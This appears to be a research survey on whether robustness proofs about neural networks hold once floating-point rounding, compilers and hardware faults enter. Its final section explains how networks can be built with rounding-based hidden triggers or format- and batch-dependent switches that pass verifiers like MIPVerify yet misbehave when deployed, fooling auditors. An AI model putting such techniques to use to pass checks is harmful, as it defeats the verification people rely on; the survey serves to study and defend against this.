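# Do properties proven about a neural network survive floating point, compilers and faulty hardware?

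## What does a proof about a neural network say, and what actually runs?

Formal verification of neural networks means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set, which testing can only sample. Engineers want such proofs for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, read traffic signs or detect malware, where a single untested input can matter. Researchers have run an annual competition between proof programs since 2020.

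Nearly all of these proofs concern a function on real numbers, evaluated exactly. This report calls that function the real-number network. Computers instead run a program, the deployed network, that rounds almost every intermediate result. A compiler has usually rearranged the program for speed, and the chips that run it occasionally return a wrong number without warning. A theorem about the real-number network does not automatically apply to the deployed network, and how much of it carries over depends on details that the theorem leaves out.

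### Networks, properties and margins

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers (say, the brightness of each pixel) and returns another list (one score per class). It consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and passes every result through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice in verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer i therefore computes

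V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where training has fixed the weights W and the biases B. A classifier's answer is normally the class with the highest score.

A property pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes it as "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network. Its example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose prototype used 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Property 3 of the benchmark states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In the formal version,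 P is a box with one interval for each measurement, and Q is a constraint on the five scores. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the property, which required knowledge of aircraft but not of neural networks.

Images do not allow this. Nobody has a formula for "all pictures of a stop sign", so researchers settle for small regions around known examples. The resulting property is robustness: no input within a distance ε of x gets a different class from x. As a formula,

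for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. The distance ‖x − x′‖ may be the ordinary Euclidean one or the largest change to any single pixel, and a radius in one measure means something quite different in the other. Robustness is also a modest property. A network that calls a cat a toaster, and goes on calling it a toaster all around the original picture, is robust there.

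Most proofs of robustness work on the margin, which is the score of the chosen class c minus the score of a competing class j:

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

If the predicted class's margin over every other class stays above zero throughout the region, the prediction cannot change. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) combines these margins into one by subtracting the highest competing score from the predicted class's score. Either way, whether the prediction can change depends on how low a margin can go within the region.

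A verifier is a program that tries to answer that question for every input in the region. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and a "true" answer serves as a certificate. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Soundness is the one that matters for safety. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample for a minute and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, but its certificates are worth very little because the search can miss counterexamples.

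### Four ways to get a guarantee

Exact solving can check a network case by case, with each ReLU assumed to be either on (its input is positive) or off. In each case the network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide whether any input in the region violates the property. With n ReLUs there can be 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids bad worst cases, but also that the worst case need not arise in practice. Their solver is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. It lets ReLU constraints fail temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits into on and off cases only where the repairs get stuck. Another approach, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), encodes the ReLUs with variables that can only be 0 or 1 and uses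 a general optimiser to solve the problem. Both approaches are sound and complete in theory, though Szász and colleagues caution that the underlying solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It passes intervals through the network layer by layer to compute a lower bound on the margin. For example, a network might have two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a margin m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.75. The sum lies in [0, 2], so h₁ does too. The difference lies in [−1, 1], which the ReLU cuts to [0, 1]. These intervals allow a margin as low as 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so the verifier cannot prove that the margin is positive.

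Yet the true margin never falls below 0.75, because h₁ is always at least as large as h₂. The interval bound is looser because it ignores the fact that both neurons share the same inputs. Splitting the region at x₁ = 0.5 tightens the bound. With x₁ between 0 and 0.5, h₂ is at most 0.5 and the margin is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. With x₁ between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.5 and the margin is at least 0.5 − 1 + 0.75 = 0.25. The margin is positive on both halves, so the property holds on the whole region. Verifiers automate this splitting, which is called branch and bound, and the better ones lose less information by carrying linear expressions through the network instead of intervals.

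Lipschitz certification skips the region altogether. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the margin can change: moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. So x is robust at radius ε whenever

m_j(x) > L_j · ε for every competing class j.

A margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 give a certified radius of 0.3. The check takes milliseconds per input, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). The hard part is finding a constant that isn't far too large. The simplest bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, so ten layers that can each double a difference give 2^10 = 1,024, even if the whole network never increases a difference by nearly that much. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean distance exactly,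 and other operations with constant 1.

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of analysing it. The program adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the winner of the vote. Two inputs close together have noisy copies that largely overlap, so a class that wins by a large margin at one also wins at the other. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a class that wins a share p of the votes, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The method works with any kind of network, but the guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, and is probabilistic because the program only estimates p from a finite sample.

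### Floating point

All four methods model the network with real numbers, but computers mostly use floating point, which is scientific notation in binary. Each number has a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. The standard 32-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The 64-bit format uses 1, 11 and 52. An implied leading 1 adds one bit to the significand, so the precision is p = 24 bits in the 32-bit format and p = 53 bits in the 64-bit format.

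When an exact result falls between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, the computer rounds it to one of them. Under the default rule of rounding to the nearest number, each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u = 2^−p, provided the result neither overflows nor comes too close to zero. The unit roundoff is 2^−24, about 6 × 10^−8, in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^−53, about 1.1 × 10^−16, in 64-bit.

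Errors this small sound harmless, and for a single operation they usually are. They stop being harmless when large numbers cancel. Take an example from Szász and colleagues,

2^24 + 1 − 2^24

computed from left to right. In 32 bits, the numbers just above 2^24 = 16,777,216 are two apart. The first sum, 16,777,217, sits exactly between two of them, and the rule for ties sends it back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. In 64 bits there is room for the extra digit, and the answer is 1.

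If the sum is reordered as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, the large terms cancel first, nothing is lost to rounding, and the 32-bit result is 1, the same as the exact answer. So these three numbers add up to 0 or 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, depending on the order of summation. The same problem occurs in 64-bit arithmetic with 2^53 in place of 2^24. A neuron in a real network may add up thousands of terms, and a graphics processor (GPU) typically splits the addition among many parallel threads, grouping the terms in whatever way suits the hardware.

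### From trained weights to a result

Several pieces of software and hardware stand between a set of trained weights and a classification, and each can change the numbers.

1. The exchange file. A converter translates the trained network into a common format, usually ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), and verifiers analyse this translation. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX lacks a formal semantics: when they checked in 2024, its documentation described the convolution operator in one sentence with no formula. Developers may also quantise the network around this stage, converting its numbers to fewer bits, which alters the weights themselves.
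2. The deep-learning compiler. This program rewrites the network into fast code for a particular chip. It may merge layers or swap one expression for another that is equal in algebra, and expressions that are equal in algebra need not be equal in floating point.
3. The kernels. These are the routines that carry out single operations such as a matrix product, and they settle the order of summation. Szász and colleagues list what that order depends on: the hardware, the memory size, the linear-algebra library, the machine-learning framework, its optimisations, and the batch size, meaning how many inputs the program processes together. An image's scores can therefore depend slightly on how many other images share its batch.
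4. The arithmetic units. They determine the precision and the rounding. Some runtimes, Murray notes, also replace results very close to zero with zero. A defective unit can return a plainly wrong number with no error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.
5. The memory. It holds the weights and the intermediate results, and a bit in it can flip from 0 to 1 or back. In the last place of a significand this hardly matters. In the top bit of the exponent it turns a 32-bit weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10^38.

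A typical verifier reads the exchange file and uses real arithmetic to analyze the network it describes. Everything further down the list is therefore outside the trust boundary, which separates what someone has proved from what they assume works.

### Two verification problems

Szász and colleagues give the deployed network a symbol of its own, r, and define it relative to an environment: the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in that order. They fold the margins into the network's output, so that robustness means "no output is negative". The usual verification problem is then to prove

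for all x in D: f(x) ≥ 0

where D is the region around the original input. The deployed problem is to prove

for all x in D that the format can represent, and for all z in r(x): z ≥ 0.

The extra "for all" causes the difficulty. In an environment that may change the order of operations from run to run, one input can produce several outputs, and r(x) is the set of all outputs that occur with non-zero probability. The three-term sum can again serve as a toy network, this time computed in 32 bits on a machine that can add the terms in any order. In real arithmetic f = 1, but r is the set {0, 1}. Themathematical property "the output is at least 1" is true of f and easy to prove, but some runs will violate it.

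A property can also fail for the real-number network and hold for the deployed one, because a negative margin may be so small that it rounds to zero. Proving the property for either network therefore doesn't prove it for the other.

A verifier can therefore be sound in two senses. It has theoretical soundness if whatever it proves is true of the real-number network, and practical soundness if whatever it proves is true of every output the deployed network can produce. The distinction is easy to miss because many verifiers do account for floating point. Murray distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the verifier's own calculation, and most of the care goes into the latter. A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so the exact real result is certain to lie between them, but the deployed network's rounded results may still fall outside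 them. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help either, because it would still be bounding the real-number network f.

The network that runs can differ enough from the one in the proof that Szász and colleagues could build networks that pass verification but misbehave when run. The annual verification competition also accounts for this difference in its rules, and in 2026 it settled disputed counterexamples by running them in one fixed software environment.

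### How large a network can a proof cover in 2026?

That competition is the best public measure of what verifiers can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools, the strongest of which combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. In 2017 some of the 186 questions in the ACAS Xu benchmark took days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

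A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties posed for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 robustness properties for two vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each, even though the proposers had cut these networks down to two or three layers. Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models, and their attention layers contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 properties, but there is some reason to doubt that result. The proposers had filtered out most cases with known counterexamples, so a wrong "proved" would rarely be detected, and ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results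 on other benchmarks.

Training a network with verification in mind makes the proofs easier but lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the competition's best certified network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, verification proves that the classification stays correct when every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range. At 8/255, the best certified figure drops to 35.5%.

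Lipschitz certification works on much larger networks. Hu and colleagues trained models with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The earlier Lipschitz-based models in their comparison had fewer than 100 million parameters. The larger model was correct and certifiably robust on 41.2% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, and a version trained for radius 1 reached 22.4%. Lipschitz-based networks have to be built for certification from the start, so the result does not extend to the billion-parameter models already in use.

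For language models, the proofs cover only parts of the system. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, concerns sentences, such as users asking a chatbot whether it is human. Two tools settled all 1,080 of its verification queries, but these cover only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes 30 numbers as input, not the much larger model that turns a sentence into those numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of single attention layers in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

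There are too many possible texts to check a language model on each one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query a model from outside may have to try every string in the set being verified, and counts about 10^47 strings of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for a vocabulary of 50,000. Practical verification therefore needs a set with structure that a proof can exploit.

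Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build such a set from synonyms and use it to bound how far a simplified, human-readable replacement for part of a language model can depart from the original. They work one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They collect the internal values that the reworded sentences produce at each layer and take their convex hull, the smallest convex region containing them. The guarantee therefore starts from values inside the model, and no proof yet connects it to the text a user types.

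## Do rounding errors break the guarantees of ordinarily trained networks?

Rounding errors can break these guarantees, but so far they have been shown to do so only at the edge of what a verifier can certify. Researchers have found false certificates for networks that nobody tampered with, but in each case they first tuned the image or the radius until the certificate only just held. The most direct search of ordinary images at ordinary radii, in 32-bit arithmetic, found no false certificates.

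### Two places where rounding enters

Lipschitz certification, which divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant to get a radius, is subject to rounding errors from both the network and the verifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the margin comes from a single run of the network. That run uses floating point, so the margin contains the network's rounding errors. The verifier adds its own rounding errors in the long numerical calculation of the Lipschitz constant and in the division.

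Rounding errors in the verifier can make it report a certified radius that is too large even for the real-number network. If only the network's arithmetic has rounding errors, the certificate holds for the real-number network, but the deployed network can still violate it.

### Errors in the verifier's own computation

Rounding can make a verifier greatly overstate a network's robustness. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that an earlier Lipschitz certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for models with tiny weights. A constant of 0 would mean that no change to the input can alter the network's answer. An attacker can produce such weights by rescaling a network's layers, but there is no sign that ordinary training does. The certifier also had two programming errors, unrelated to rounding, that led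 to false certificates.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for this kind of error systematically. They started with linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The certified radius of an input x is exactly its distance from the dividing plane, R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. In real arithmetic, no perturbation smaller than R can change x's class, so attacks within that radius should succeed 0% of the time.

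Checking whether an attack stays within the radius R requires computing a distance, which also introduces rounding error. The paper therefore uses two definitions of a successful attack. Under its weak threat model, an altered input counts as inside the radius if ordinary floating-point code computes a distance of at most R. Under the strong threat model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance must be at most R.

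On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack's success rate rose with the number of inputs and then levelled off, at about 50% in the weak model and about 5% in the strong one. The 50% arises because rounding makes the computed radius too large about half the time and too small the other half, and an attack is possible only when the radius is too large.

Trained classifiers gave more varied results. The researchers trained 45 linear support vector machines, one for each pair of digits in MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. In the weak model, they found violations for 44 of the 45, affecting up to 23.24% of the test images. In the strong model, they found violations for only 11, affecting at most 0.16% of the images. The difference matters because a violation found in the weak model may involve an image that is actually slightly outside the certified radius.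 One certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and the image that appeared to violate the guarantee lay at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924.

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues reported results only in the weak model. They took an unaltered test image, found a nearby image that the network put in a different class, and then tested whether a verifier would certify exactly that distance. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly did so for 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%) on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons. It did so for 60.76% of images on a second network, trained to have only positive weights and biases in its hidden layer. β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier, wrongly certified 2.6% of the images for a network with a single hidden neuron. Some of these errors may not come from rounding in the narrow sense, because optimisation software usually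 accepts a solution that satisfies its constraints to within a preset tolerance, which can be much larger than a rounding error.

Certifying slightly less than the computed radius, say R − γ for some small constant γ, is not a general remedy because nobody knows how large γ has to be. The overestimate grows with the number of features and operations and with the size of the numbers involved. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear model whose computed radius was off by as much as 1,000. The relative error was minute, because the radius was above 10^16, but a fixed γ has to cover the absolute error. Jin and colleagues also report that it is easy to build a linear classifier with adversarial examples inside R − 0.1. Any safe γ would have to come from an analysis of the particular calculation.

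### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing makes the verifier and the network hard to separate, because the same vote over noisy copies of the input produces both the classification and the measurement used to compute the certificate. It also has its own weak point in the step that adds the noise.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrated this with a function of a single pixel value x between 0 and 1. The function subtracts 210/255 from x, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result equals x. In real arithmetic the two are always equal, so the function is 1 everywhere and has no adversarial examples. In floating point, rounding sometimes makes the result differ from x in the last digits.

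Noisy copies of 210/255 survive the round trip practically every time, because they were themselves made by adding something to 210/255. With 100,000 noisy copies and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the near-unanimous vote supports a winning share of at least 0.994, and the usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26. Noisy copies of 0 survive only about 46% of the time, so the majority vote there is the opposite. But 0 is only 210/255, or about 0.82, from the certified point. This is well within the certified radius, so the certificate is wrong by a wide margin.

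Rounding broke the assumption that two nearby inputs have largely overlapping noisy copies. After rounding, each starting value can reach only some of the numbers the format can store, and a different starting value reaches a slightly different set. For one value, the overlap may still be 99%. But a colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and if half of them each have a 99% overlap, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10^−7. A classifier sensitive to the last digits can therefore tell the two images apart almost perfectly. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that smoothing certifies at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though every one has an adversarial example within distance 1.

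Ordinary training would not produce that classifier. Finding out whether ordinary models are affected requires a sound version of the method for comparison, and Voráček and Hein provide one for inputs that come in fixed steps, such as image pixels. Their program draws each noisy pixel directly from a finite list of allowed values instead of adding noise to the image. It does this using random integers and probabilities computed in advance to high enough precision. The result is equivalent to adding perfect Gaussian noise and then rounding to the nearest allowed value, which removes the last digits that leaked information. On the one-pixel example, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

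On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the repair hardly changes the results. At noise level 0.5, both the sound and the unsound method certify 50.2% of 500 test images at radius 0.5. Across all the noise levels and radii compared for this network, the two methods never differ by more than two images. If the program reuses the same noise for every image, the repair increases the time per image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. The unsound certificates for this network were therefore probably fine, but the sound method was needed to find that out.

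The one contrary claim comes from Jin and colleagues, who reported successful attacks on smoothing for up to 21.11% of MNIST images, with an ordinary network underneath. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. They suspect that the attack found votes that came out wrong by chance, since it tried many candidate images and apparently counted a bare majority for the wrong class as a success. This fits the original numbers, which fell from 21.11% to 4.79% when Jin and colleagues raised the number of noisy copies from 100 to 10,000. More copies make a vote less noisy but don't reduce rounding errors, so most of the effect was probably sampling noise.

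### Errors in the network's execution

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied the other kind of error in two small image classifiers that they had trained for robustness and not modified afterwards. They first looked at how a network's scores respond when a single pixel changes by at most 10^−6. No ReLU switched on or off over that range, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly, but the computed scores jumped about erratically.

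Jumps this small can change a classification only where two scores are almost tied, so the researchers looked for near-ties. They took test images that the verifier MIPVerify had certified and dimmed them until the certificate only just held. MIPVerify is complete, which means that in principle it finds the true worst case in the region and leaves no safety buffer. At the edge of certification, the worst image in the region has a margin barely above zero, and a little rounding error can push that margin below zero.

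Whether rounding errors break a network's guarantees depends on the code that runs the network. Jia and Rinard tested five implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. All five compute the same function in real arithmetic and were available in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The table shows how many false certificates Jia and Rinard found for each implementation, out of 32 images per dataset.

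| Implementation of convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of the 320 attempts produced false certificates. Of these, 32 came from the Winograd algorithm, which needs fewer operations but rounds less accurately. The other 238 attempts failed, either because the verifier ran out of time before the image was close enough to the edge or because the verifier's arithmetic differed too much from the network's for a near-tie in one to be a near-tie in the other. MIPVerify's solver also works in floating point, so its rounding, as well as the network's, may have contributed to some of the 82.

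These counts come from images chosen for being borderline, so they can't be used to estimate how often a certificate for an ordinary photograph is false. Jin and colleagues objected that Jia and Rinard's starting images were synthetic, and presented their own attack as stronger because it used unaltered test images. But in their neural-network experiments, they first tuned the radius to make the certificate borderline, much as Jia and Rinard had tuned the image.

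Another result suggested that many verifiers might be safe in practice. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, a verifier that uses loose bounds and so tends to underestimate robustness, on the same MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the dimmed ones, because its loose bounds left a margin for rounding error.

### Ordinary images at ordinary radii

Murray tested whether such a buffer is enough, using the certifier by Tobler and colleagues on three of its original networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The certifier relies on Lipschitz constants, which are pessimistic. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own computation contains no rounding errors, and any false certificate must come from the network's execution.

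His first search asked only whether false certificates exist. It started from test images, moved towards the boundary between two classes and looked for certified points there that a rounding error could undermine. It found 30 for each network and then stopped. Murray rechecked every one in exact arithmetic. The radii depended heavily on the number format:

| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
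|---|---|
| 64-bit | about 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |

For comparison, the standard radii for these networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. The largest 32-bit radius is about 70,000 times smaller than the smallest of these. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gap is only a factor of 15 to 35.

Murray's second search covered every test image that the certifier accepts at the standard radius. These were most of the images in MNIST and Fashion MNIST and a little under half of those in CIFAR-10. Within that radius of each image, he looked for another valid image, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, that the 32-bit network would classify differently. He found none for any of the three networks.

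### Why the radius makes the difference

A certified image passes the test m(x) > L·ε, where m(x) is the computed margin, L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin and ε is the radius. Two quantities protect the certificate. The slack is the amount by which the image passes, m(x) − L·ε. The conservatism is the amount by which L·ε overestimates how far the true margin falls between x and the other image x′. Murray's condition is that x′ can refute the certificate only if

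rounding error at x + rounding error at x′ > slack + conservatism

where each rounding error is the size of the error in the computed margin.

Suppose L is 10 and the two rounding errors add up to 10^−5. At a radius of 0.3, the test requires a margin above 3. Suppose an image has a margin of 3.5, and the true margin falls by only 1.5 on the way to x′. The slack is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 and the conservatism is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so they total 2. The rounding errors would have to be about 200,000 times larger to break the guarantee.

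At a smaller radius of 10^−6, the test requires a margin above 10^−5, and an image near the boundary passes with 1.2 × 10^−5. If the true margin again falls by half of what the test allows for, the slack is 2 × 10^−6 and the conservatism is 5 × 10^−6, for a total of 7 × 10^−6. Because this total shrank with the radius while the rounding errors did not, it is now smaller than the rounding errors, and the certificate can fail.

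The same condition explains the earlier attacks. A complete verifier is not conservative, and Jia and Rinard removed the slack by dimming the image. The formula for a linear classifier is not conservative either, and an attack at exactly the computed radius leaves no slack, so the direction of rounding determines whether it succeeds.

### Is a negligible error worth worrying about?

There is a reasonable case for not worrying about rounding errors. Voráček and Hein argue that the errors will likely be very small in Lipschitz-bounded networks, because such networks barely amplify small disturbances from one layer to the next, and the results of Murray's second search support this. A robustness radius of 0.299999 is also as useful in practice as one of 0.3. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no certified-robustness software in deployment, so as far as they knew, nobody was relying on the certificates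 they broke.

However, a proof is supposed to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Murray is clear that his search is incomplete, so failing to find a counterexample for an image doesn't prove that none exists. The evidence that the certificates for these three networks are sound in practice is therefore testing rather than proof. The search also covered only three small networks in one number format, and only inputs with 8-bit pixel values. Sensor readings and other measurements often don't come in such fixed steps.

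Rounding errors matter more when an attacker chooses the inputs, because an attacker can search for the thin layer where two scores nearly tie, while a chance input will rarely land there. They also matter more for some properties than for others. A robustness radius is a somewhat arbitrary number, so it can be reduced slightly to allow for rounding. But a rule that forbids a collision-avoidance network to advise "clear of conflict" applies to a region that engineers chose for a reason, and one bad output anywhere in that region breaks the rule.

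The more serious weakness is that slack and conservatism protect an ordinary network's certificate only if the rounding errors are small, and a verifier that uses real arithmetic never checks their size. The errors happened to be tiny in the three trained networks. Murray also made altered versions with nearly the same accuracy and exactly the same Lipschitz constants, and the certifier still issued certificates for them as before, even though their rounding errors were about a million times larger.

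## Can a network be built to pass verification and behave differently when run?

Someone who chooses a network's weights can make rounding change its answers completely, even on ordinary inputs, while verifiers still certify it. All the known cases are laboratory demonstrations, and a close inspection of the weights would expose some of the rigged networks. But these attacks become possible when the network comes from someone else, which is also when people most need a certificate.

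### Certifying a stranger's network

Jia and Rinard found their borderline images by acting as an attacker who can choose inputs but can't change the network. They also considered an attacker who supplies the network, for example to a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept it, and they fooled the loose verifier CROWN with an altered network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) expect authorities to certify AI systems, perhaps with the help of verifiers. A developer who can fool the verifier could then get an unsafe system approved.

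Such a developer can also wait until the network is certified to choose the order in which the final program adds numbers, because the authority certifies the network's weights and structure but not that order.

### Why the gap has no upper limit

When a program adds up n numbers t₁, …, tₙ, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|)

where u is the unit roundoff. This limit depends on the sizes of the individual terms, not on the size of their sum. Ordinary training tends to keep the terms moderate, so the error stays far below most margins.

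An attacker can make a sum depend on the order of addition by choosing enormous terms that cancel. In an example from Zombori and colleagues, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 2020 if the large terms cancel first.

Later layers can multiply this difference by any weight the attacker chooses. The sum works as a switch that rounding turns on or off, and the rest of the network can behave in completely different ways depending on the switch. Rounding can then change the class even when no scores are nearly tied.

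### A trigger that disappeared in the verifier's arithmetic

Zombori and colleagues attacked MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Jia and Rinard also used. MIPVerify's solver does floating-point sums in an order that can't be controlled from outside the solver. The deployed network adds its terms in an order that preserves a small term. The solver's sum loses that term, so MIPVerify concludes that part of the network always outputs zero.

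The deployed network therefore agreed with the real-number network, and the verifier was wrong about both. MIPVerify's method is sound in exact arithmetic, but rounding in the solver made the tool unsound even for the real-number network.

The first test used a tiny network with one input between 0 and 1 and two possible classes. Zombori and colleagues drew 500 random values for one parameter and combined each with 17 values of another, which gave 8,500 versions. They used MIPVerify to check whether the network classified any valid input differently from the input 0.75. Every version had such an input, but MIPVerify reported for all 8,500 that there was none, with each of three solvers: the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK.

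They then added a switch to an existing MNIST classifier, which its developers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One corner pixel is black in every MNIST image, and brightening that pixel slightly activates the switch. The network then reports the next digit up, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. On normal images, the altered network is as accurate as the original, at 98.11%.

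Brightening the pixel by about 0.05 is enough, so every test image has a triggering copy well within the radius of 0.1. A correct verifier would report that 100% of the images are vulnerable. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

Zombori and colleagues also ran four other verifiers on their networks. They describe these tests as preliminary, with no tuning and only the changes needed to load the networks.

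| Verifier | One-input network | MNIST network with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Missed the other class in all versions | Reported 4.38% of images vulnerable instead of 100% |
| ReluVal | Found the other class | Could not process the network |
| Neurify | Missed the other class at large radii | Certified all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Found it, but missed it in a modified version | Certified 180 of 980 images |
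| RefinePoly | Not tested | Certified 33 of 980 images |

All of the certificates in the last column are false. A bug may partly explain Neurify's result, because some of its bounds came out infinite or undefined. ReluVal, which did best, propagates intervals and rounds them outwards, but it rounds by a fixed amount, and Zombori and colleagues think someone could design an attack specifically for ReluVal.

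### Shaking the weights

Their proposed defence is to change every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. This barely affects an ordinary network. Changing each weight of the original MNIST classifier by up to one part in a billion left its accuracy at 98.11% and MIPVerify's result at 4.38%. But the hidden switch works only if enormous terms cancel exactly, and even this tiny change leaves a large remainder.

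The remainder is about equally likely to be negative or positive. If it is negative, a ReLU turns it into zero and the trigger permanently stops working. If it is positive, the trigger still works, but the quantity that the solver previously lost is now far too large for that to happen. In a perturbed MNIST network whose trigger still worked, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3% of test images. With larger perturbations, of up to one part in a thousand, the figure fell to 75.85%.

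A single perturbation is not enough, because half the time it disables the trigger and the verifier then examines a harmless network. Zombori and colleagues suggest either repeating the test with fresh perturbations or approving the perturbed network instead of the original. If each perturbation has a one-half chance of disabling the trigger, ten in a row would all disable it only about once in a thousand attempts. Approving the perturbed network seems neater, since the customer then runs the network that the verifier examined.

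The defence is specific to this attack. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and conclude that a reliable verifier must account for how the deployed network represents numbers and the order in which it adds them.

### Networks whose behaviour depends on the machine

More careful arithmetic in the verifier would have prevented MIPVerify's mistake, but Szász and colleagues showed that this does not solve the whole problem. Their networks give different answers to the same image in different environments, with the same weights and no trigger in the input.

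The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit, so a network that contains it can switch its behaviour according to the number format, whatever the image. One classifier that Szász and colleagues built was correct on 98.11% of test images in one format and 0.11% in the other. Random guessing among ten digits would have scored about 10%, so the 0.11% reflects deliberate misbehaviour rather than numerical breakdown.

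This is worse than the false certificates for ordinary networks, which took a careful search to refute. A robustness certificate covers the original image as well as its neighbours, so if the deployed network misclassifies the original image, running it once on that image refutes the certificate.

Other networks in the study behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. Szász and colleagues ran their networks on CPUs and GPUs with different batch sizes, since both the processor and the batch size can affect this order. Such a network could behave well for an auditor who feeds it one image at a time and badly for a customer who processes images in large batches, even with the same weights and images.

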